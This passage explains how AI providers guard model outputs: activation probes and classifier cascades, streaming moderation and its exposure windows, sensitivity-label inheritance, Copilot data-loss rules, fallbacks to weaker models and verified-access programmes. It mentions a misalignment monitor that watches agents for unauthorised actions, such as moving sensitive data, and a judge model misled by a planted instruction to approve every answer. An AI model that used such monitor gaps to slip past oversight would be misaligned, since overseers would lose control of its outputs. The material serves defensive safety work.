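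During the shared opening, the probe receives the same activations in both cases. With an ordinary loss, the harmful answer pushes its score up and the harmless answer pushes it down. For a score *p*, the combined loss is −ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.5. The probe would therefore learn to give a harmless paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful. A system using it would have to set a high threshold or block many ordinary introductions.

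Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe sees the most harm:

loss = Σₜ *w*ₜ × BCE(*y*, *m*ₜ)

*w*ₜ = exp(*m*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*m*ₛ/*τ*)

Here *y* is the label, BCE is the binary cross-entropy of the probability that *m*ₜ gives, and the sum in the second formula runs over all the scored tokens, so the weights add up to 1. This weighting is called a softmax. The temperature *τ* controls how uneven the weights are. As *τ* approaches zero, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token, and as *τ* grows, the weights become more equal. The researchers used *τ* = 1.

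The table works through the example with invented logits and treats each answer as having only two positions, the opening and the ending.

| Answer | Label | Logit at opening | Logit at ending | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, correctly caught | Harmful | −4 | 4 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Instructions, missed | Harmful | −4 | −4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
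| History, correctly released | Harmless | −4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| History, false alarm at the end | Harmless | −4 | 4 | 2.02 | 4.02 |

In the first row, the probe scores the opening as harmless and the instructions as harmful, as its developers want. Equal weights still produce a large penalty, because the opening belongs to an answer labelled harmful. The softmax gives the opening a weight of about 0.0003, so the penalty almost disappears.

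The weighting still penalizes the probe for missing a harmful answer. If the probe gives low scores throughout, as in the second row, both positions have equal weight and the loss is high until the score rises somewhere. A harmless answer needs a low score at every position, because a single confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight. This matches how a streaming system works, where one high score is enough to stop the text.

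Weighting every confident score more heavily, whether high or low, would have brought back the original problem, because the confident "harmless" score at the start would have counted as much as the confident "harmful" score at the end.

### What the probe costs and how well it works

Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma 3 models to illustrate how much less computation a probe needs than a separate classifier. They assume that the guarded model has 46 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. The probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token. By this estimate, the classifier needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe. If the guarded model had twice as many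 layers and twice as many activations in each, the classifier would still need more than 5,000 times as many.

The probe also needed less training data. The researchers used about a quarter of their full dataset and found that more didn't help. They replaced the original labels with probabilities from a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, though the original labels worked about as well.

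They then compared the probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 conversations from red-team tests, with every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. One classifier was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other was about a third of its size. The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one. Removing the averaging, removing the softmax weighting, or using activations from fewer layers made the probe worse.

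These results come from recorded attacks, so the attackers weren't adapting to the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so it would be poorly suited to making the final decision on requests from chemists or biologists.

A probe has to read a model's activations, so a company that only receives text from somebody else's model normally can't add one. Even a company with full access has to train a new probe for every model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

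### Combining cheap and costly classifiers

Before adding the probe, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from two separate language models. A small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which used about three times as much compute per exchange. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it screens, the small one uses about 0.33 units for every exchange, and the larger one adds an average of 0.10. The small classifier therefore accounts for about 77% of the 0.43-unit total.

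Improving the larger classifier could therefore save little more compute. The researchers replaced the small classifier with the probe, which uses almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. This reduced average compute to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure.

The paper compares the computing costs of four systems, taking the older pair of separate classifiers as 100:

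| System | How it checks responses | Share reaching the larger classifier | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Separate input and output classifiers | No cascade | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads the whole conversation | No cascade | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Small classifier, then a larger one | About 10% | 27.8 |
| Production system | Probe, then probe and classifier together | About 5.5% | 3.5 |

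The two-stage cascade accounts for only part of the fall from 150 to 27.8. The researchers also switched to a newer model and a more efficient pipeline, and the updated larger classifier alone cut the figure to a third, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The fall from 27.8 to 3.5 comes almost entirely from the probe.

Anthropic's summary of this work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the added cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running the guarded model, in this case Claude Opus 4. The 3.5% figure has a different baseline but is consistent with this one, because Anthropic's first published classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

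As the first part of a cascade, the probe can raise many false alarms because users don't notice when it passes a harmless exchange to the larger classifier. In the trial on live traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe passed on would have ended in a refusal.

Misses are more serious because a harmful response that the probe doesn't pass on never reaches the larger classifier. Developers therefore set the probe's threshold low. For the two-stage cascade, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold at which the probe passed on the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-team tests.

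The larger classifier does not replace the probe's score when it receives a case. The system combines the two logits:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives a response a logit of 2, or an 88% chance of harm. If the classifier gives it a logit of −4, the combined logit is −0.7, or 33%. If the classifier gives it a logit of 1, the combined logit is 1.55, or 82%. With an illustrative threshold of 50%, the system would release the response in the first case and block it in the second. Either logit can outweigh the other if it is far enough from zero.

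Combining scores works best when the two parts make different mistakes. On the red-team conversations, the larger classifier's ranking of responses matched the small classifier's more closely than it matched the probe's. Adding the probe to the larger classifier improved detection much more than adding the small classifier did, probably because the separate classifiers all learn from the text, while the probe uses the guarded model's own processing of it.

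The researchers chose the weights for these comparisons using the same conversations they used to measure the results, which usually makes a combination look a little better than it is. The effect is probably small here, because weighting the probe and the classifier equally worked nearly as well as the best weights they found.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, but the first tier only checks whether the topic is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A student's question about how vaccines work should therefore reach the second tier, even though nothing about it is suspicious. Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm and would ideally not flag the question.

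Detecting a topic is easier than judging harm, and an attacker usually has to keep the conversation on the topic to get a useful answer. The first tier also doesn't need retraining when OpenAI changes which biology questions it accepts. But the second tier, which is more expensive to run, has to read a lot of harmless science and programming, so the design saves the most when few users discuss the restricted topics.

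In the first tier, all three GPT-5.6 models use an updated version of the topic classifier from earlier releases. Sol and Terra, the two more capable models, also have topic classifiers that read activations. A conversation goes to the second tier if any of these classifiers flags it. Using several classifiers raises recall but also sends more harmless conversations onward, which is a reasonable tradeoff when the next step is another check instead of a refusal.

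The second tier, the safety reasoner, is a model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard that judges the response against OpenAI's written threat taxonomy. Unlike Anthropic's final score, its decision doesn't include a weighted contribution from the first tier. That makes sense, because the fact that a response is about biology is only weak evidence that it is harmful.

Sol and Terra have another set of activation classifiers for higher-risk uses. These classifiers can pause the response for a second check. Activations are useful for this because the system can read them as the model writes, whereas a reasoning model needs time to produce a result.

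The monitor is stricter than the model's own training and blocks some dual-use help that the model would otherwise give, such as advice on improving a method for modifying a toxin. Exceptions for vetted researchers are probably easier to add with a written taxonomy than with a classifier that has learned a single boundary from examples.

OpenAI also trains the model to refuse requests for biological misuse, and keeps this training separate from that of its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. This addresses the overlap that Karne found between safety monitors and trained refusals. But separate training doesn't guarantee different mistakes, since the same requests may still be difficult for both the model and the classifiers.

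### Changes since GPT-5.6

The basic design has lasted through at least the next generation of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same topic classifiers and safety reasoner, along with the activation classifiers that can pause a response. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later that month, use the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

Most of the changes for Astra were to other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes more work on training the model to refuse and on detecting misuse that spans several conversations. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests and the monitor uses more context. Looking across conversations extends the idea behind the exchange classifier, since a response that looks harmless within one conversation may look harmful given what the same user asked for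 the day before.

Astra has a separate monitor for misalignment, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for. It reads the conversation and the model's reasoning and actions, and checks for behaviour such as moving sensitive data without permission. It can pause or end a conversation, but it runs alongside the model without holding each step for review, so OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. An output classifier can withhold a harmful answer, but it can't reverse an action the model has already taken, such as deleting a file.

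GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, still has system-level classifiers for biology. Before the release, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested versions with these classifiers on and off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the classifiers off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, but every version with the full safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

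## How the sensitivity of a response is determined

Unlike a stored file, which may already have a sensitivity label, a response is new text, so the system must assign it a tier before checking whether the reader may see it. The system can use inheritance, which gives the response the highest tier among its sources, or inspection, which searches the response for sensitive content. Inheritance doesn't depend on the response's wording, and inspection usually doesn't depend on its sources, so the two methods fail on different responses.

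### The highest tier wins

The inheritance rule comes from military computing. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began a mathematical model of security for computers shared by people with different clearances. Under the model, a user may not read a file above their clearance, and a program reading a file may not write to anything at a lower level. The second rule, known as the star property, prevents a program from copying a secret file into an unclassified one that anybody could read.

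An AI assistant that reads documents and writes an answer is a program of this kind. While it has a Confidential document open, its answer must be at least Confidential. In a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell (1974) simplified the check by giving each program a current level, so the system makes one comparison instead of checking every open file. An assistant could similarly keep track of the highest tier it has read.

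Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, put the rule in a general form, which Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, treats as the theoretical basis for models like Bell and LaPadula's. Denning's operator ⊕ joins two security classes by giving the lowest class that is at least as high as both. If a result depends on sources with classes *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, it may go to a recipient with class *B* only if

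*A*₁ ⊕ *A*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *A*ₙ → *B*

where the arrow means "may flow to". When the classes form a single ladder, as sensitivity tiers do, joining them just means taking the highest:

tier(response) = max(tier(source 1), …, tier(source *n*))

The system releases the response if this tier is no higher than the reader's.

Suppose Tom, a supervisor who may read Internal material, asks when the new Leeds warehouse opens and how to get a parking pass. The assistant retrieves three documents:

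| Document | Tier | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | Public | The Leeds warehouse opens on 3 March |
| Staff guide | Internal | The facilities team issues parking passes |
| Board paper | Confidential | The York warehouse will close in June |

The model answers, "The Leeds warehouse opens on 3 March. Ask the facilities team for a parking pass." The highest source tier is Confidential, so the system withholds the answer, even though Tom is allowed to read both documents that the facts came from. If the system had removed the board paper before the model read it, the same answer would have been classified as Internal and Tom would have received it.

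### Why the rule is so strict

A response's sensitivity depends on all the documents used to produce it, including any it does not visibly draw on, and a summary does not get a lower tier than its sources. Denning argues against more lenient rules with an arithmetic example. If a program could add a secret number to a public one and treat the total as public, a user could add zero and read the secret. Similarly, if every summary of a Confidential document counted as Internal, a user could ask for a summary that left nothing out.

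A source can also affect an answer that contains none of its words. Denning calls this an implicit flow. If a program sets *b* to 0 only when *a* is 0, the final value of *b* can reveal something about *a* even when the program never changes *b*. In Tom's case, the assistant might normally mention parking at York too, but leave it out after reading that York will close. A colleague who noticed the omission could guess why. A model may not cite everything that influenced its answer, so the cautious choice is to count every document it was given when determining the answer's sensitivity.

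In a long conversation, this choice can give later answers too high a class. Denning describes older systems in which a program's class could only rise, and one of them, ADEPT, set the class from all the files the program had opened. A chat assistant that keeps earlier documents in its context has the same problem. After one question about a Confidential board paper, a later answer about the canteen menu would also be Confidential unless the user started a new chat.

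Raising a label can reveal something. Denning points out that an object disappears from a user's view when its class rises above the user's clearance, and somebody could use the disappearance as a signal. If the assistant refuses to tell Tom about parking in Leeds, he may reasonably suspect that it has found something confidential about the warehouse.

Organisations often restrict data by subject as well as by sensitivity level. In Denning's lattice, each item has a set of categories, such as medical, financial and criminal, and these sets are combined when items are combined. An answer based on a medical record and a bank statement therefore belongs to both the medical and financial categories, and only readers cleared for both can see it.

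### When the source label is too broad or missing

The rule assumes that one label fits everything in a document. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) gives the example of a personnel document that contains office addresses, job descriptions and performance reports. A manager may read the reports on their own staff but not those on other departments. Excluding the whole file denies the manager the addresses and the permitted reports, while including it gives the model reports that the manager may not see.

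If each passage or database field had its own label, an answer based only on the addresses could be Public. Denning suggests something similar for databases, with separate controls for names, salaries, and pairs that link a name to a salary. But a person or program has to assign all those labels, and the retrieval system has to keep them attached when it splits a document into pieces for the model.

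Fazlija and colleagues propose a different remedy, making the model itself follow the access rules as it writes. They intend this to supplement ordinary access controls. That is sensible, because a model that has already read other departments' reports can leak them through a single mistake. Withholding those reports prevents the model from quoting them, but it can sometimes still infer a restricted fact from permitted information.

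Missing labels are a more ordinary problem. A response can inherit only labels that exist, and many old files have none. Microsoft's *information protection and governance* blog acknowledges that its software may never have classified files that nobody has opened in years, although AI tools can still read them. Microsoft has raised the limit on automatic labeling to 500,000 files a day per customer, but an archive of hundreds of millions would still take more than a year to label.

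### Searching the text for sensitive data

Inspection needs no label on the source. The simplest method is a regular expression, a pattern that describes how a piece of text is laid out. A pattern for Canadian social insurance numbers could look for three groups of three digits. Many other nine-digit strings have the same layout, so software can also test the check digit with the Luhn algorithm:

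1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If doubling gives a number above 9, subtract 9.
3. Add all the digits. The number is valid only if the total is divisible by 10.

For 123-456-782 the total is 40, so the number passes. For 123-456-789 the total is 47, so it fails. About one random string in ten will still pass, and a pass doesn't prove the number belongs to anybody. Patterns also miss numbers written out in words or split between sentences, unless someone has written patterns for those forms.

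An entity recogniser is a model trained to mark names, addresses and other kinds of data using the surrounding words. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for AI applications on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, combines a recogniser with patterns that the operator writes. Unlike Copilot's data-type rules, Guardrails can check the finished response. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists 31 built-in types of personally identifiable information (PII) and related data, from names and ages to passwords and bank account numbers. The operator can have the filter block the whole response, mask the sensitive parts, or only report what it found, and can choose different actions for prompts and responses.

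Context lets the recogniser make distinctions that a pattern can't. It should treat "Jane Doe" as a name, but "Jane Doe Street" as part of an address and "John Doe Organization" as an organisation. The same string of digits might be a user ID in one sentence and an encryption key in another. AWS therefore advises operators to avoid submitting single words or short phrases, which give the recogniser little context. This lack of context could be a problem for one-line answers, such as a bare account number in reply to a question.

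Recognising a type of data still doesn't determine who may read it. The filter's settings specify types and actions but not readers, so an operator who wants bank details masked for everyone except payroll staff would need to apply different settings to the two groups. The built-in types also don't include salaries, diagnoses or unannounced mergers. In the earlier example, the filter might mask Dana Reyes's name, but none of its built-in types covers the sick leave or the unpatched payroll server.

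The AWS filter also doesn't check the instructions a model sends to a tool, because they aren't part of the response text. An agent that saves files by calling a tool could therefore save a customer's email address that the same filter would have masked in a chat.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can judge a response against a written policy, given the reader's role. This is the only kind of inspection with much chance of catching a paraphrase. "The two firms will be one by June" contains no name, number or secret phrase, but the model can recognise it as news of a merger. The model may not have enough information to determine whether the merger is still secret. The sentence is harmless if the companies announced the merger yesterday, but its wording doesn't show whether they did.

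Giving the judge the source documents and their labels would help it decide. But a judge that reads a Secret memo and approves an Internal answer is doing what the star property forbids. Bell allowed exceptions for trusted programs if someone had shown that they would not leak information, but testers can usually only estimate how often a language model errs. The text the judge reads can also mislead it, for instance if a document contains instructions to approve every answer.

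The table shows the likely results for four invented sentences when the reader is allowed to see Internal material. The judge is given the policy and the reader's role but not the sources.

| Sentence and source | Patterns | Entity recogniser | Judge | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Her card number is 4111 1111 1111 1111", from an unlabelled spreadsheet | Flag | Flag | Flag | Miss |
| "Priya Shah earns £82,400", from a Confidential payroll file | Miss | Flag the name only | Probably flag | Flag |
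| "The two firms will be one by June", from a Secret memo | Miss | Miss | Uncertain | Flag |
| "The firm has an office in Leeds", from the same memo | Release | Release | Release | Flag needlessly |

Inheritance doesn't depend on wording, so it catches the paraphrase but also flags the harmless sentence about Leeds. Adding inspection would catch the card number. If inspection could overrule inheritance, the sentence about Leeds would be released, but so, probably, would some paraphrased secrets. The number of secrets released would depend on the detector's accuracy, which varies with the kind of data.

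### What Copilot controls before it answers

Microsoft 365 Copilot relies mainly on controlling what the model reads. Every prompt runs with the permissions of the person who typed it, so Copilot should retrieve only material that this person could open. For encrypted files, Microsoft also requires the right to copy text out of the file. If the person can only view the file, Copilot can offer a link to it but not a summary.

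If these permissions are correct, inheritance adds no protection when the response goes to the person asking. In Denning's lattice, a reader who may receive every source may also receive anything made from them. In practice, companies often give people access to more files than they need, and an assistant can find in seconds a file that its owner assumed nobody would look for.

Administrators can add data loss prevention (DLP) rules that stop Copilot from processing items with chosen labels. Microsoft notes that an excluded item can still appear in the citations, although Copilot doesn't use its contents. The citation doesn't give the user new access, since they already have permission to open the item. The rule prevents Copilot from copying the contents into a summary, which the user might then forward to somebody else.

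When a DLP rule finds sensitive data in a typed prompt, Copilot either refuses to answer or answers from internal data without using the prompt in web searches, depending on the administrator's settings. In Microsoft's example, Contoso blocks prompts containing Canadian addresses or EU debit card numbers. An employee who pastes in a customer's Canadian address gets a message instead of an answer, even if they only wanted to format a letter.

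These rules don't scan files that users upload with a prompt, and the label rules don't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. Until recently, the label rules also covered only files stored in Microsoft's cloud, because the software used a file's cloud address to look up its label. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced a change that has Word, Excel and PowerPoint supply the label directly, so the rules also work on files stored on a laptop. From January 2027, Microsoft plans to preview rules that detect sensitive data in unlabelled files and in attachments.

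In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2026) lists data loss prevention (DLP) protections that apply before Copilot writes a response. They cover prompts, external emails and grounding data, which is the material Copilot retrieves to answer a question. The notice lists no DLP protections for the finished response. Microsoft's classifiers can search responses for sensitive data, but Microsoft describes using the findings in reports for administrators, not to withhold the text.

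Excluding a document from the grounding data has an advantage over inspecting the answer, because Copilot can't paraphrase a document it never read. But the exclusion can fail, as it did in one incident in 2026, and the documentation describes no DLP check on the answer that would catch the mistake.

### How Copilot labels what it writes

Copilot uses label inheritance mainly to protect text after the first reader has it. In a chat, Copilot displays the highest-priority label from the data it used, so the user knows how sensitive that data is. When Copilot creates a document from labelled files, the document takes the highest-priority label and its protection settings. In Microsoft's example, a proposal based on a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief on competitors becomes Highly Confidential, and only people with the right permissions can open it.

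The inherited label replaces a lower one already on the document, even one that a person chose, but doesn't replace a higher one. If Copilot can't apply the label, for instance because the company hasn't made it available to that user, it doesn't add the text. The user can change an inherited label afterwards, or remove it if the company doesn't make labels mandatory. Users can therefore correct a label that is too high for a harmless sentence, but they can also lower the label on a real secret.

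Microsoft ranks labels by a single priority number, which is simpler than Denning's lattice but loses information about categories. Suppose only personnel staff can open files with one label, only finance staff can open files with another, and the finance label ranks higher. Denning's rule would require access to both kinds of file to read a document based on both. Under Microsoft's ranking, the document would get the finance label, so finance staff could read material from the personnel files. A company could avoid this by creating a stricter label for mixed material, but someone would have to apply it.

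Some labels don't carry over to the response. Microsoft warns that when a company labels a whole Teams workspace Confidential, the messages inside don't inherit that label, so a summary of them won't display it. The label on a meeting invitation covers the agenda but not the date or the list of recipients. The answer to "What meetings do I have on Monday?" can therefore be unlabelled, while an answer about the agenda is labelled.

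The behaviour also varies by application, and Microsoft's pages give conflicting accounts of how. *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*, a Microsoft training page, states that text in Word and Excel takes the label already on the file, and that replies in Teams take the label of the meeting or chat. Other Microsoft pages state that content in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook inherits the label of its source files, and that Copilot doesn't recognise labels on Teams meetings and chats. If somebody adds a summary of a Highly Confidential file to a document labelled General, the training page implies that the document stays General, but according to the other pages its label rises. The training page recommends testing how labels behave in the applications people use, which seems wise.

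Group conversations need a stricter test because other people also read the response. In Denning's model, information may go to a group only if every member may receive it, so when tiers form a single ranking, the limit is the lowest clearance in the group. Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, checks only the permissions of the person who asked. Microsoft acknowledges that the agent could summarise a document that other members of the channel can't open. It warns the person asking about this risk, and administrators can turn the agent off, but they can't use DLP rules to keep labelled files out of its summaries.

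## What happens to a flagged response

A system that flags a response can refuse, pause for a second check, mask the sensitive words, answer in less detail, send the request to a weaker model, or ask the user to prove who they are. These actions differ most in how much they hinder the user when the flagged response was harmless.

| Action | What a wrongly flagged user loses |
|---|---|
| Refuse | The whole answer |
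| Pause and check again | A short wait, if the second check is right |
| Redact | The masked words, and sometimes the sense of the sentence |
| Answer in less detail | The specifics, perhaps without knowing they are missing |
| Send to a weaker model | Some quality, and sometimes money |
| Ask for proof of identity | Time and privacy, or all access for people who don't qualify |

Checking also has a cost for users whose responses are never flagged, because they may have to wait for the check to finish.

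### Waiting for the check

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. Suppose a model writes 600 tokens at 60 tokens a second, and each check takes 0.04 seconds. The system could check the whole answer before displaying it, check and display 50 tokens at a time, or display everything immediately and check it in the background.

| Method | First words appear | Answer complete | What the user may see before a flag |
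|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 10.04 s | 10.04 s | Nothing |
| Hold each batch of 50 tokens | 0.87 s | 10.04 s | Earlier batches that passed |
| Display immediately | 0.02 s | 10 s | Everything up to the flag |

Holding batches barely delays the end of the answer, because the model generates the next batch while the classifier checks the previous one. Harmful text can still get through, however. If harmful instructions begin at token 221, the fifth batch contains 30 harmful tokens. If the classifier detects them, it blocks that batch, and the user sees only the harmless opening. If it requires more text to detect the harm and flags the sixth batch instead, the user has already seen those 30 tokens.

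Amazon's cloud service lets operators choose when its filters release text. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the filters by default hold each piece of a response until they have scanned it. In the other mode, they pass text on immediately and block later pieces once they find a problem. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), a paper on moderating text as it streams, calls the resulting gap an "exposure window". An application could delete the text from the screen, but the user may already have copied it.

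Even a short window can let sensitive data reach the user before the check finishes, because a password or salary takes only a few tokens, whereas usable instructions for making a weapon take many more. AWS doesn't support masking in the faster mode, presumably because the user already has the words that masking would hide.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated the delay from checking a response after every sentence or part of a sentence. The average response had 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model during every check added 576 milliseconds in total. Letting it write the next piece during the check added 36 milliseconds in total, at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote faster than the checks could run, and the delay rose to about 103 milliseconds. Delays could be longer on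 a busy service, where checks may have to queue.

### Recognising harm in an unfinished response

A classifier trained on complete responses can do badly on partial ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested such a classifier with 7 billion parameters. It wrongly flagged 7% of harmless responses when it classified each one whole, but 37% when it reclassified the text after every token.

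Repeated checks give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If each of 12 batches had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless response would have a 5.8% chance of at least one. The real increase is usually smaller, because successive checks cover mostly the same text and tend to give the same result.

Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on about 29,000 responses, with labels for individual words and whole responses. The 7-billion-parameter version caught 97% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. On average, the monitor detected the harm within the first 18% of a response's tokens, or 108 tokens of a 600-token answer. The prompt may account for some of this speed, since the monitor receives it too and nearly all the harmful responses in the dataset followed harmful prompts. But the dataset has about 6,000 harmless answers to harmful prompts,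 so the monitor couldn't do well by judging the prompt alone.

An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious tokens before stopping the response. As Li and colleagues raised the number required, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low number for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags a response only after two suspicious tokens in a row. To train it, the developers had to find where harm begins in each response. They cut the response off at each token and had several models continue it. They marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text up to that token to be unsafe. The second condition matters because a model may continue a harmless opening in a harmful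 way.

People marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses, and the classifier's first flag fell within that sentence almost 86% of the time. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, judging partial text lowered performance by an average of about two points compared with the version that reads whole responses. Harm was harder for the classifier to locate when the text included the model's reasoning, which is often long and poorly structured.

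*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026), a newer comparison, shows how much the false-alarm rate an operator accepts matters. It tests three ways of checking a small model that serves one user on one graphics processor: the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard as a separate guard, an activation probe, and the researchers' own system, ToRA, which reuses the model's weights and stored calculations, with small trained additions for detecting harm. The researchers set each threshold to flag at most 5%, and then at most 1%, of a set of safe responses.

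| Checker | Harmful responses caught at 5% | Caught at 1% | Median delay at 5% | Median delay at 1% | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard | 84.7% | 61.0% | 7 tokens | 17 tokens | 86% |
| Probe | 71.8% | 48.5% | 7 tokens | 12 tokens | 1.6% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 59.5% | 5 tokens | 8 tokens | 3.5% |

The delay starts when the response becomes unsafe. At 60 tokens a second, even a 17-token delay lasts less than a third of a second, so the missed responses are a much bigger problem than the late flags. Moving from the 5% limit to the 1% limit lowered every checker's recall by more than 23 percentage points. The added times may not apply to large services, which process many users' requests together and have less idle computing capacity for a system like ToRA to use.

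Yu and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence classifier caught 90.5% of harmful responses within their first two sentences, averaged over five test sets. It also flagged 7.4% of harmless responses at some point. That rate would be far too high for a general chatbot, but it is probably lower on ordinary traffic because the test sets concentrate on dangerous subjects.

*Predict, Don't React* proposes forecasting whether a response will become harmful, instead of judging only what the model has written so far. This could stop a response before any harmful words appear, but a wrong forecast would block an answer that would have stayed harmless. The operator could only discover that mistake by letting the model finish the answer out of the user's sight.

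### Pausing for a second check

Pausing a flagged response makes false alarms less disruptive. When the activation classifiers in GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra pause a response, a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. OpenAI's system then either blocks the response or resumes sending it.

Suppose the activation classifiers wrongly interrupt 2% of harmless responses, and the second check wrongly confirms one in 50 of those interruptions. The system then pauses 2% of harmless responses but blocks only 0.04%. If the activation classifiers could block responses on their own, the system would block the full 2%. The activation classifiers still have to react quickly, because a pause can't remove text the user has already seen.

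GPT-6 Astra also pauses when its misalignment monitor detects an action that the user may not have authorised. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues. In other products, such as the programming interface (API), the task stops. Asking the user is sensible because they know whether they wanted the model to, for example, delete a file. User review wouldn't prevent deliberate misuse, since an attacker would approve the action.

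OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A false alarm could be particularly disruptive in an overnight task, because the user may not discover until morning that it stopped.

### Sending the request to a weaker model

Anthropic's models often respond to a flag with a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the request. The application reruns the request in the same conversation, tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describe what happens for each kind of request:

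| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Some work on building frontier language models | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's private reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

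A fallback to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. A fallback would do little to prevent a data leak, because a weaker model that reads the same confidential memo can repeat it just as well.

Anthropic outright blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning, including requests to repeat it word for word. It calls this category "distillation", a term for training one model on another's output. Users can still ask Claude to explain why it did something.

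The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, saved memories and material from connected applications. A harmless request to summarize a folder could therefore trigger a fallback because one file describes how to build malware.

After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation, but editing the message often helps. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they choose whether to edit the message or send it to a weaker model. Developers using the API have to set up fallbacks themselves. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

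The user may have to pay for a false alarm. If a classifier stops a response partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already written, and charges separately for the weaker model's answer. It credits the cost of reloading the conversation into the weaker model. If the classifier blocks a request before any output, Anthropic doesn't charge if the flag was for cybersecurity, but does if it was for biology, distillation or language-model development. It charges for these requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says that these three categories have its lowest false positive rates.

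ChatGPT and Codex let users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. OpenAI offers this option because its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and it accepts that this will inconvenience some harmless users.

### Proving who is asking

A weaker model may not be much use to a security tester who needs a working exploit. Both companies therefore offer more access to vetted people and organisations.

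OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is open to individuals who verify their identity and to organisations that apply for their teams. It permits more help with defensive work in authorised environments, such as analysing malware or testing patches. Individuals must also turn on extra account security to keep using the models with the strongest cybersecurity abilities. Trusted Access for Biology Research is for organisations, and OpenAI considers the institution and its intended use. Neither programme removes monitoring or permits the highest-risk kinds of help.

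Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens the cybersecurity restrictions on Opus 4.8. Organisations that already use that model through the program can also get Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but the program doesn't yet include Opus 5.5. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research. An independent biologist seems to have no equivalent route at either company.

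OpenAI may also follow a flag with verification, asking the owner of a high-risk account to apply for trusted access. By the time an application succeeds, the user has probably had to finish the original task some other way.

### Removing words or leaving out details

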